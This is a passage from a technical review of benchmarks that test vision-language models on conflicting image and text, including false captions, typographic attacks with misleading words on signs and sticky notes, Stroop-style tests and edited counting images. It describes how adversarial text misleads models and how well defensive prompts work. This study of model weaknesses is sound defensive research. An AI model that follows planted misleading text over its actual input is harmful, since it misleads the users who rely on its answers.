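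On all 250 figures, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-235B score 78.9 and 80.8 for describing charts, and 0.57 and 0.75 for resisting misleading questions. The two models look like an exception if their description scores on bar charts alone, 88.9 and 88.6, are compared with their resistance scores on a subset of 100 figures, 0.58 and 0.74. That comparison is unfair because the resistance scores cover all three chart types, and the larger model describes line plots and pie charts three to four points better.

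A straight line fitted to the eight models predicts a resistance gap of about 0.04 for this pair, but the actual gap is 0.18. The smaller model is about 0.05 below the line and the larger one 0.08 above it, while the typical error is 0.07. Neither is a striking outlier, but a description score isn't enough to choose between models this close together.

A partly false caption can also raise a model's overall description score while introducing false statements into the description. About 70% of each altered caption was still true, and models used that part. On the 100 figures, Llama 4 Maverick scored 82.0 with no caption and 84.8 with the altered one, but its descriptions agreed with the caption on about a quarter of the false claims they addressed.

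### How the false text is written

A model's accuracy when image and text conflict depends heavily on how the false text is worded. In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) kept the image, question and answer options fixed and varied only the accompanying text. One version contradicted the image without favouring any option. If the image showed a green star, for example, this text might say that the star is not green. Another version supported a particular wrong option without naming it, which it could do by comparing the star to a ripe tomato.

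The text that hinted at one wrong option did by far the most harm, with accuracy drops of up to 53.1%, while plain contradiction usually had little effect. The six models were a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. The larger models were more accurate with no text or true text but not consistently more robust, and in some cases they lost more accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT, by contrast, improved steadily with size. In the Qwen3-VL family, caption resistance also changes unevenly with size, falling from 0.43 at 8 billion parameters to 0.30 at 30 billion, then rising to 0.54 at 235 billion.

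Scores also depend on which model wrote the false text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired 499 images of strange scenes with false sentences that described what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences, and 68.0% on 100 images for which GPT-4o wrote them. Three other models also did better with GPT-4o's sentences, but Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, which had led with Gemini's, fell behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5. A ranking from one set of false captions may therefore partly reflect which model wrote them.

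*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents ConText-VQA, a dataset with generated messages that argue for a wrong answer. One round of such conversation lowered the performance of 11 models by more than 48.2% on average. The models may have been following an insistent user, which is not quite the same as relying on a caption.

### Reliance differs between arithmetic and charts

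A model's reliance on text or image can depend on the task, even when the instructions are neutral. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) made one source progressively harder to read and measured how far each model shifted towards the other. In the arithmetic task, the image showed one word problem as printed text and the prompt contained a different one. In the chart task, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question.

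They measured preference from the probabilities that the model gave the two answers:

m = (log p(text's answer)) / (its length in tokens) − (log p(image's answer)) / (its length in tokens)

A positive m means the model favours the text. Blurring the image should raise m, and corrupting the letters of the text should lower it. For every item, the team subtracted the shift caused by blurring the image from the shift caused by corrupting the text. A positive result means the model reacts more strongly to the corrupted text, and a negative result means it reacts more strongly to the blurred image.

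Five of six open models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to damaged images on arithmetic problems, but all six reacted more strongly to damaged images on charts. For Idefics3-8B, the median difference was +3.9 on GSM8K, the larger of the two arithmetic sets, and −2.2 on charts, where a positive value means a stronger reaction to damaged text. GPT-5.6-Luna showed the same reversal in its written answers, and Gemini-3.5-Flash also reacted more strongly to damaged images on charts.

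One kind of damage might have been more severe than the other, so Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each lowered accuracy when the model had only the damaged source. The reversal remained. It also remained when they replaced each chart with a picture of a table containing the same numbers, so bars and axes are not the cause. The report still differs from the chart or table because it states the value outright, while the model has to find the value in the image.

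This experiment measures how a model responds when a source becomes hard to read, not which source it prefers when both are clear. It also doesn't compare how models rank on the two tasks. But a single label such as "text-biased" would misdescribe most of these models, and a single conflict score could too, so a company that wants to process charts should test models on charts.

### Tests that ask for the contradiction

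None of these experiments gives full credit to a response that only points out that the sources disagree. In CLASH, pointing out the disagreement is the only correct response. Pan and colleagues reuse CLASH but give each item one answer supported by the image and another supported by the text, so the same reply to the same item can be right in one test and wrong in the other.

*CrossCheck-Bench* examines in more detail how models find contradictions. It has about 15,000 question-answer pairs at three levels of reasoning and divides the task into seven basic capabilities, which helps to show where a model fails. For example, to notice that a typed invoice total differs from the scanned one, a model has to read both numbers, recognise that they refer to the same thing and compare them. Le and colleagues cite the benchmark among evidence that VLMs often struggle to detect contradictions and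 then side with the text.

A model could be good at reporting contradictions but poor at resolving them. The reverse is also possible, since a model might always answer from the image and never mention the caption. Popordanoska and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on CLASH greatly improved detection, so a low detection score may partly reflect how rarely models are trained to give this kind of reply. Detection tests also need items without a contradiction, because otherwise a model that always reported a conflict would get full marks.

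Refusals cause a similar scoring problem. Some of Qwen3-VL-4B's refusals in CMC-Bench might be sensible reactions to contradictory evidence, but they still lower its accuracy. The same refusals would be given credit on a test like CLASH if the model named the conflict. If MMMU scores predicted accuracy under one of these scoring rules, they might not predict it under the other.

### When trusting the text is reasonable

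People supply captions and documents because these usually help, so a model that believes them isn't necessarily making a mistake. True descriptions raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 79.5% to 92.3%, and false ones lowered it to 28.7%. If a share q of the descriptions is true and the rest are false, adding them helps overall when

92.3q + 28.7(1 − q) > 79.5

which requires q to be above 0.80. For Qwen2-VL-7B the threshold is 0.83. A user whose captions are right 95% of the time gains accuracy from either model, even though both do badly on the conflict items. Average accuracy is the wrong measure if the rare false captions come from an attacker or lead to expensive errors, as with phishing pages.

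Basavaraj and Chandel use a stricter standard for individual items. An ideal observer with two independent sources adds up the evidence from each, measured as the logarithm of the odds. If the image alone makes "green" 20 times as likely as "red", and the caption alone makes "red" five times as likely as "green", the observer should still favour "green" by four to one. With a badly blurred image, it should side with the caption. They measured each model's answers with only the image, only the text, both and neither, and estimated how much weight it gave to each source:

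combined evidence = w(image) × image evidence + w(text) × text evidence

An ideal observer would give both sources a weight of 1. The text's weight divided by the image's was 1.32 for LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B, 1.23 for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 0.94 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.68 for InternVL3-8B. The two LLaVA models therefore gave the text too much weight even by their own estimates of the evidence, while InternVL3-8B gave it too little. The method answers part of the objection because it doesn't penalise a model for following a clear caption over an image it can't interpret. But it doesn't check whether the model's confidence in each source is justified, so a model that was fully confident in every document could look ideal and still be easy to mislead.

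Whether a model made an error also depends on what it was told. The tests differ considerably:

| Test | What the prompt said about the sources | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | The text may contain errors | The image's answer |
| Oamen and colleagues, false captions | Describe what the figure shows | Agreement with the figure |
| Oamen and colleagues, misleading questions | Say so if something is not in the figure | Rejecting the premise |
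| Basavaraj and Chandel | Nothing | The image's answer |
| Ghosh and colleagues, charts | The sources conflict and neither has priority | Neither answer |
| Lai and Huang | The image has priority | The image's answer |

The objection is strongest against Basavaraj and Chandel's conflict scores, because their prompt listed the false statement as a retrieved document and gave no reason to doubt it. It is much weaker against Deng and colleagues, who warned the models, and weakest against Lai and Huang, whose standard prompt already gave the image priority.

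Lai and Huang also tried a more forceful instruction to trust the image, with these results on the strange images with Gemini's false sentences, in per cent:

| Model | Standard prompt | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 77.8 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 41.7 | 62.3 |
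| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 50.5 |

Five of the six models improved by 14 to 43 points, far more than the four to six points that Deng and colleagues gained with older models. Some errors that look like a failure to see the image are therefore failures to prioritize it, and a clear instruction can correct some of these. Only the top two models swapped places in the ranking (ρ = 0.94). However, changing the instruction shifted GPT-5.1's score by more than the gap between the best and worst of the other five models under either prompt.

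## Experiments with misleading text inside the image

False text can also appear in the image itself, on a shop sign, a label or a handwritten note. A VLM has to read such text to be misled by it, so better reading could make it more vulnerable, although better judgement about what to trust could reduce the risk. According to *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025), Goh and colleagues discovered these typographic attacks in 2021, when they showed that a short word on or near an object could change how the image model CLIP classified it. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) tested four early open VLMs and found that the more powerful ones were harder to distract but still vulnerable.

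### Photographs with altered signs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, asked 20 recent VLMs to give the coordinates of the place in a photograph. Buildings, plants and road markings suggest a location, and so do signs, which makes it possible to set one kind of clue against the other. The team took 5,111 scenes from web photographs and street views and made four edited versions of each. A VLM chose up to three pieces of text in each scene and wrote the replacements, and an image-editing model put them into the picture. Here are the mean accuracies of the 20 models:

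| Version | Text on the signs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The real text | 47.1 |
| Blank | None | 37.7 |
| Similar | Different text that suits the region | 44.4 |
| Random | Unrelated text in another language or script | 30.7 |
| Adversarial | A real place name from another continent | 29.9 |

Accuracy here is not the share of correct answers. Each guess earns a score that depends on its distance from the true location:

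score = 100 × e^(−0.005 × distance in km)

A guess 138 km away scores 50, and one 1,000 km away scores less than 1.

Accuracy is 17.2 points lower on the adversarial version than on the original, but only 7.8 of those points come from adding a false place name, and the other 9.4 come from losing the true text. Editing the pictures seems to have little effect by itself, since accuracy on the similar version is close to accuracy on the original.

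Random text lowered accuracy almost as much as false place names did, but it increased the average error less. Compared with the blank version, the average error rose by 959 km with random text and by 1,577 km with false place names. Random text isn't a neutral control, though, because a sign in another script is itself a clue to the location.

The following rate, the share of guesses within 50 km of the place named on the false sign, ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Li and colleagues could calculate it only for the 1,732 scenes in which a mapping service found coordinates for that place. In one scene, Gemini 2.5 Flash's guess was 2 km off without text. When the image included a sign welcoming visitors to the port of Marseille, its guess was 9,575 km off, and ten of the 20 models placed the photograph near Marseille.

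False place names moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's guesses an average of 907 km towards the named place, but the median movement was zero. A moderate average drop can therefore come from a few very large mistakes among many harmless cases.

The photographs that were easiest to locate lost the most accuracy. When the real signs included a street name, an address or a local business, models scored 59.7 on the original and 34.5 on the adversarial version. When the signs had only text that could appear anywhere, such as global brands, the scores were 45.3 and 34.0. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared once the signs were false, so the models' advantage on the first group had come largely from reading the signs.

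The prompt included no warning that signs might be false, so some of these errors are reasonable. But real signs can mislead too, as in Li and colleagues' example of Holland, Michigan, where the town's name suggests the Netherlands but the surroundings look North American.

### How well accuracy predicts robustness

Li and colleagues conclude that capability on clean images doesn't determine robustness to conflict. They give each model two summary scores. The capability score is its average accuracy on the original and blank versions. The robustness score combines four quantities:

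robustness = 0.22 × retention with random text + 0.44 × retention with false place names + 0.17 × error term + 0.17 × following term

Retention here means accuracy divided by accuracy on the blank version. The error term falls as false place names push guesses further from the true location, and the following term falls as the following rate rises. All four terms range from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-VL-30B, they are 0.864, 0.849, 0.633 and 0.761, which gives a robustness score of 0.80.

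The rank correlations below are this report's calculations from the scores that Li and colleagues publish:

| Measures compared | All 20 models | Ten most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy and adversarial accuracy | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Capability score and robustness score | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Original accuracy and following rate | −0.64 | −0.14 |

The correlation of 0.96 is consistent with the paper's conclusion. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy on the blank version multiplied by retention. The best model is 2.4 times as accurate as the worst on the blank version, while the highest retention is only 1.4 times the lowest. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how well the models locate photographs, even when the signs are false.

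The robustness score largely removes those differences, and its correlation with capability is 0.67. With 20 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. More capable models tend to be more robust, but there are large exceptions. Seed-2.0-Lite ranks fourth in capability and 15th in robustness, while Qwen3-VL-30B ranks 14th in capability and fourth in robustness.

Among the ten most capable models, the correlation is only 0.25, but the relation may not be weaker for them. Their capability scores vary only about a third as much as those of all 20 models, which alone would reduce a correlation of 0.67 to about 0.3. The interval for ten models is also very wide, from about −0.5 to 0.8. Still, someone choosing among these ten would learn little about robustness from their capability scores.

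The three correlations fit the conclusion that capability doesn't determine robustness. They also show that accuracy on the original photographs is an excellent guide for choosing the model that will most accurately locate photographs with false signs, but a poor guide for avoiding models that false signs can redirect. Seed-2.0-Pro, for example, ranks third on the original photographs but has the highest following rate of the top ten, 15.9%, about twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

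Models with higher original accuracy tend to have a larger conflict drop in points (correlation 0.71). But they also tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy (correlation 0.60 between original accuracy and retention, when retention is measured from the original version).

### Two Qwen models in opposite order

The clearest reversal is between two sizes of Qwen3-VL:

| Model | Original | Blank | Adversarial | Following rate |
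|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.9 | 34.2 | 29.0 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.8 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 16.9% |

The two models are almost equally accurate without text. True signs raise the larger model's score by 8.3 points and the smaller one's by 4.7, while false place names lower the larger model's score by 9.0 points and the smaller one's by 5.2. The larger model seems to rely more on signs, which helps it on the original photographs but hurts it when the signs are false.

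This reversal appears in both collections of web photographs but in neither set of street views. In the Google street views, the smaller model is already slightly ahead on the originals, and in the Baidu street views, the larger model stays ahead. The order also depends on the kind of conflict, as the larger model was more resistant than the smaller one to Oamen and colleagues' false captions.

A model that relies on true signs isn't always vulnerable to false ones. True signs raise Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 14.7 points, the largest gain of any model, but false ones lower it by only 5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite gains 11.2 points from true signs and loses 10.7 from false ones. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between the gain and the loss is 0.05.

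### Limits of the comparison

The capability and robustness scores both depend on accuracy on the blank version. If a model scores high on that version by luck, its capability score rises and its retention falls, which lowers the correlation. The effect is small here. Replacing the capability score with original accuracy, which isn't part of the robustness score, gives correlations of 0.66 for all 20 models and 0.23 for the top ten.

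Model family has more influence. The four Gemini models rank first, second, third and fifth in robustness, and all four are among the ten most capable. Without them, the correlation between capability and robustness falls from 0.67 to 0.54. A Gemini model also chose which signs to alter and wrote the false text. A different writer might have produced a different ranking, as with Lai and Huang's false sentences.

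The correlation of 0.96 shows that skill at locating photographs predicts conflict accuracy on the same task. That skill is different from what MMMU measures, and it doesn't always improve in newer models. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 but scores 40.3 on the original photographs, compared with 55.7 for GPT-5. A general benchmark might therefore predict conflict accuracy much less well.

A model can get better at noticing the conflict without getting better at identifying the location, and vice versa. Li and colleagues asked two models to list the visual and written clues and say whether they disagreed, then repeated the test with an instruction meant to protect against misleading signs. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 49% of the conflicts, up from 14%, but its accuracy fell from 38.3 to 37.3. GPT-4o mini detected fewer conflicts, 19% instead of 33%, but its accuracy rose from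 15.1 to 18.7.

### Handwritten notes beside objects

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) used a task that is almost trivial without the misleading text. They took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word on a sticky note beside the object, such as "taxi" next to a clock. For the clean version, they covered the word with a patch in the note's colour. The model has to choose between the object and the word. With only two options, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and every wrong answer on the conflict version is the misleading word.

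Of the 111 models in the study, 99 are CLIP-type classifiers, which cannot hold a conversation. They turn the image and each possible label into lists of numbers, then pick the label whose list is most similar to the image's. They are relevant here because many VLMs use one as their vision encoder. The handwritten words lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 26 points on average, and Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable link between a classifier's size and its drop in accuracy.

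Training data made a much larger difference. Among classifiers with the same architecture, ViT-B-16, OpenAI's version fell from 97.6% to 39.7%, while a version trained on a web collection filtered by its captions fell only from 98.4% to 91.8%. Their clean scores were only 0.8 points apart, so they were of little use in predicting this difference.

Some weak classifiers lost no accuracy when misleading words were added. One trained on a medium-sized selection from DataComp scored 89.8% on the clean photographs and 90.6% with the misleading words. The same architecture trained on a much larger selection scored 98.9% and 79.3%. The second classifier was better at recognising objects but had lower conflict accuracy, perhaps because it had also learned to read. This resembles the inverse pattern that Teney and colleagues found in other image tests.

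The 12 models that do converse gave these results, in per cent:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
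| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-Llama3-8B | 98.1 | 39.5 |

Clean accuracy varies by about 2 points and conflict accuracy by 57. Their rank correlation is 0.63, but the clean scores are so close together that their order is partly due to chance, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.9. An easy clean test is little use for predicting such large differences. A harder general benchmark might predict them better, as MathVista did for the false captions in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

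Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model reduces vulnerability in these models, but the evidence is mixed. In both the LLaVA and Gemma families, the middle size does no better than the smallest, and only the largest does much better. LLaVA's largest version also uses a different language model, Yi instead of Vicuna, so size may not be the cause of its improvement. Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion parameters but does worse than the largest LLaVA and Gemma models.

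The models' ranking is stable across tests of this kind. Westerhoff and colleagues also ran the 12 models on RTA-100, an older collection of 1,000 photographs by another team. Conflict accuracies on the two collections have a rank correlation of 0.97. Replacing the handwriting with computer-generated text gives 0.95. Noise in these tests therefore wouldn't explain a low correlation with a general benchmark. However, the tests share a question format, and their agreement doesn't show that the ranking holds for other kinds of conflict, such as false captions.

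*SCAM* also includes one small comparison with MMBench. The team rebuilt LLaVA-1.5-7B with a different vision encoder, which on its own had scored 74.8% on the misleading photographs, compared with 33.9% for the original encoder. With the new encoder, the model's MMBench score fell from 64.3% to 60.2%, its clean accuracy from 97.2% to 89.7% and its conflict accuracy from 54.7% to 45.5%. General and conflict scores fell together, but this is a single pair of models, and the team didn't tune the training for the new encoder.

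Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt had little effect on the models' vulnerability. In Lai and Huang's experiment, by contrast, a stronger instruction to trust the image made most models much better at resisting false sentences. The experiments used different models and tasks, but the results may differ partly because the misleading word in a typographic attack is part of the image.

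### Conflict tests from psychology

Psychologists have studied this kind of interference in people since the 1930s. In the Stroop test, a person names the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, such as "RED" in blue ink. In the Flanker test, the person identifies a central symbol and ignores the ones around it. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave versions of both tests to 47 VLMs. They added photographs with false labels, such as "skateboard" on a tennis racket, and false descriptions, such as "miserable" on a picture of an elated person. The benchmark has 4,410 questions and compares performance when the cues agree and when they conflict.

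Mean accuracy was 0.85 without conflict and 0.57 with it. Wang and colleagues also made harder "squared" items that contain a second conflict. Accuracy on these fell from 0.63 to 0.30.

The averages for ordinary items don't match the paper's breakdown by type. In that breakdown, accuracy without conflict is at least 0.859 for every type, so no weighting of the types can produce the reported average of 0.852. A simple average of the types gives 0.94 without conflict and 0.81 with it. The breakdown may cover different models, but the mismatch leaves the size of the average gap uncertain.

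The effect varied widely between types. In the Stroop task of naming a colour, accuracy fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, a difference that chance could explain. A false word over a photographed object lowered accuracy from 0.98 to 0.81. False descriptions of properties such as mood or style had the largest effect, lowering it from 0.97 to 0.56. A single score for resistance to text would therefore depend heavily on the mixture of questions.

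Model size had opposite effects on the ordinary and squared items. Larger models showed less interference on ordinary items, where their accuracy was similar with and without conflict. On squared items, small models performed at chance whether the cues agreed or conflicted, while larger models did better than chance when the cues agreed and worse than chance when they conflicted. The larger models understood enough of the task for the false cue to mislead them, while the small models apparently guessed.

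Conflict accuracy on the hardest items therefore makes weak models look more robust than strong ones. So conflict accuracy could rise with general ability on one set of items and fall with it on another simply because the second set is harder.

Wang and colleagues compare these results with those of people under time pressure. People given less than about 400 milliseconds also score below chance on conflicting items, but they recover when given longer. The paper treats a model's size as the counterpart of a person's thinking time and argues that enough computation resolves the conflict. But it compares different models, which also differ in their training, rather than varying the computation of a single model. Even the largest models didn't recover on the squared items.

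The team also asked two questions about each picture of a labelled object, one about the word and one about the object. Models averaged 0.82 on the words and 0.72 on the objects. Across models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.61, and only 0.24 for coloured words. So a model that can read the word when it conflicts with the picture may be much worse at identifying the object.

### Looking robust by ignoring text

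A model can score well on the tests with sticky notes and altered signs if it can't read the misleading words or never uses them. Such a model would be of little use for driving, which requires recognising pedestrians and reading road signs. Waseda and colleagues built RIO-Bench to measure both abilities on the same scenes. For each of 3,166 test photographs, they ask one question about an object and one about the text in the scene. They then add a misleading word where it doesn't cover the real text, and ask again.

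Here are the results for six open models, in per cent. The object questions have four options, and the reading scores measure agreement with people's answers:

| Model | Objects, clean | Objects, misleading word | Reading, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 |
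| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 72.3 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B reads text least accurately of the six models but has the highest conflict accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reads text most accurately and is the most accurate on clean objects, but it ranks fourth when the misleading word is present. Six models are too few for a useful correlation, and Qwen3-VL-8B reads well and is still among the more robust. But someone who chose a model by conflict accuracy alone might pick one that can't read half of the text in a scene.

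A model may also avoid being misled because it doesn't notice the text. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) printed sharply outlined words over softly shaded ones. People read the shaded text 96% of the time, but none of six recent commercial models read it more than 1% of the time, even with instructions explaining how to find it. If the shaded text were the misleading cue in a conflict test, these models would appear robust.

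Waseda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training models in two ways. The first training set contained only questions about objects in images with misleading words. Training on it raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on such questions from 68.3% to 97.6% but lowered its reading score from 54.5% to 15.3%. In the second set, half of the examples were reading questions with misleading text elsewhere in the scene. Training on this set gave 97.0% accuracy on the object questions and a reading score of 53.2%, close to the original.

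The first method lowered reading scores by different amounts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell only from 84.6% to 80.9%, while Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. With balanced training, both models scored about 84% on reading and over 98% on objects with misleading words, so resisting misleading text doesn't have to make a model worse at reading. However, a conflict score for objects alone doesn't show whether a model uses text selectively or has partly lost the ability to read.

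The training experiments also suggest that the language model can learn when to disregard misleading words. When Waseda and colleagues applied balanced training only to the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM's accuracy on objects with misleading words rose from 65.9% to 98.5%, as high as when they trained both parts. Training only the vision encoder lowered accuracy to 62.3%. This fits the finding that the more robust encoder did not help LLaVA. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the weakness lies in the encoder, since VLMs built on vulnerable encoders tend to be vulnerable themselves. The encoder may still determine how strongly the misleading word registers.

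The near-perfect scores after training probably overstate the improvement. After the first kind of training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 98.4% on clean object questions and 99.7% when the misleading word named the wrong option most similar to the right one. A misleading word shouldn't make a question easier, but in this benchmark it always names a wrong option, so a model can learn to rule out any option written in the picture. The model would then make mistakes on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Adding such photographs to the test would show how much of the gain comes from this shortcut.

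## Experiments with images that contradict expectations

An image can contradict a model's language prior even when the text contains nothing false, as the picture of Snow White with six dwarfs does. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a puma to give it a fifth leg. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" is neutral and easy, but the usual answer, four, is wrong for this image.

Counting the legs and recalling the usual number give the same answer on an ordinary photograph, like most of those in general benchmarks, but different answers on the edited one. In this kind of test, the "following rate" is the share of questions on which the model gives the usual answer, here "four".

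### HallusionBench

HallusionBench (2023) became the early standard for such tests. It contains 346 figures, 181 of which were edited by hand, and yes-or-no questions about both the originals and the edited versions. For example, if a table of medal winners is edited so that a different country leads, a model that answers from general knowledge will be right about the original and wrong about the edited version.

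The benchmark measures accuracy in three ways: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, the share of figures for which it answers every question correctly, and the share of questions that it answers correctly for both the original and the edited figure. A model that guesses scores about 50% on the first measure but only about 25% on the third. GPT-4V led the first results with 31.4% on the third measure, not far above guessing.

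Later scores are hard to compare with that figure because leaderboards often average the three measures. For example, Ahmed and colleagues' result of 56.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be close to chance if it is a share of all questions, but far better than GPT-4V's result if it is a share of pairs. The same ambiguity affects HallusionBench's correlations with MMBench and MMMU.

### Counting familiar things

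Many HallusionBench questions mention the expected fact, so the wording may cause some of the errors. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, avoided this by asking neutral questions, mostly about counting. They used image editors and code to alter familiar subjects, and people checked the generated images. The test has 1,392 images, including copies at three sizes.

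The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them answered every question about a set of 66 unaltered images correctly. Here are their average results on the main test, in per cent:

| Subject | Typical change | Accuracy | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on the Adidas logo | 6.1 | 93.0 |
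| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | Two equal circles made unequal | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| Average | | 17.1 | 75.7 |

The average understates the problem for familiar objects because it also covers illusions and grids. The illusions row includes unaltered illusions, for which the usual answer is correct, and the grids are new patterns that the models could not have learned in training. For the first five subjects alone, accuracy is 9% and the following rate is 87%.

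The models also failed on questions that required no counting, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They scored 100% on the original images and 25.1% on the altered ones, where guessing would give 50%. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised counting accuracy by just 1.9 points.

Removing the background had a much larger effect, raising accuracy to 38.1% and lowering the following rate to 35.1%. This suggests that the surroundings help trigger the usual answer. The ranking also changed, as o4-mini fell from first to last and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from third to first. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.6. Five models with similar scores are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives little reason to trust small score differences on this test.

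Clean accuracy can't predict any of these differences, because all five models scored 100%. Overall ability doesn't reliably predict them either. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.7% overall, with 84.7% on chess pieces but only 4.8% on animals. Moondream-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that can point to each object it counts, scored 33.3% overall and 74.4% on animals. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary open model, scored slightly higher than the 72-billion one (16.6% against 13.9%), and its following rate was 15 points lower.

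### Newer models

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They made 554 pairs of images, and the two images in each pair differ only in the number of one part. For example, a rabbit may have four ears, or a car six wheels. Most of the numbers are small because models miscount large numbers even when they have no expectation about the count. Each question has four options, including the true number and the usual one.

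Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual number on 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number on 11.4%. These results are much better than those of Vo and colleagues, but the tests differ in their subjects and the size of the changes. The answer options explain little of the difference in results, since accuracy without them was 46.8%.

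High accuracy on ordinary images did not guarantee high accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on the ordinary images, with 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored higher on the altered images, with 64.6% and 62.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that, except in the Gemma 3 family, larger models did better on altered images than smaller models in the same family. Vo and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen2.5-VL.

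People scored 97.5% on the altered images, but that figure is based on the majority answer of 25 people for each image. They had also passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew what to expect. Vo and colleagues tested people individually on the animals and found that the changes were easy to see with enough time. People got 93.8% of the altered images right when they saw each image for two seconds, but only 50% when they saw it for 0.2 seconds.

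### Whether models miss small details

Perhaps the models do not detect the extra leg. A high following rate doesn't rule this out, because a model that detects only four legs gives the usual answer without relying on expectation.

Some results support this explanation. Vo and colleagues measured 17.6% accuracy for logos on shoes but 0.4% for logos on cars, where the emblem takes up much less of the picture. They also gave o4-mini tools for zooming and cropping, which it used on about 30% of questions. It got 52% of those right, compared with 25% overall. But the model chose when to use the tools, so it may have used them on easier questions.

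Tripling the images' width and height, however, raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%. A simple classifier could also recover the leg count from the output of one model's vision encoder, so at least that encoder had encoded the extra leg.

The best evidence that models rely on expectation comes from images with parts removed. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when a part was missing, but only 22–36% when there were extra parts. A model that reports four legs on a three-legged animal has reported a leg that isn't there, rather than overlooked one. It may be treating the fourth leg as hidden, as a person might with a side view, but that would still be reliance on expectation.

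If a model overlooked one of three tails, it should answer "two", not the usual "one". Yet 77% of all wrong answers on the altered images were the usual number. Missed details probably explain many of the failures on car logos, but they can't explain this pattern as a whole.

### Whether the images are too unnatural

Expectations are usually correct. Suppose one puma photograph in 100,000 shows five legs, and a model miscounts four legs as five in one photograph in 1,000. The model would then miscount about 100 four-legged pumas for every real five-legged one, so even when it counts five legs, the correct answer is almost certainly four. It would make fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs by relying on the expected number rather than its count.

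A warning should remove this justification. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw, average accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The lack of a warning therefore cannot fully explain the models' errors. Relying on expectations is also risky in medical imaging or factory inspection, where the rare case is often the one that matters.

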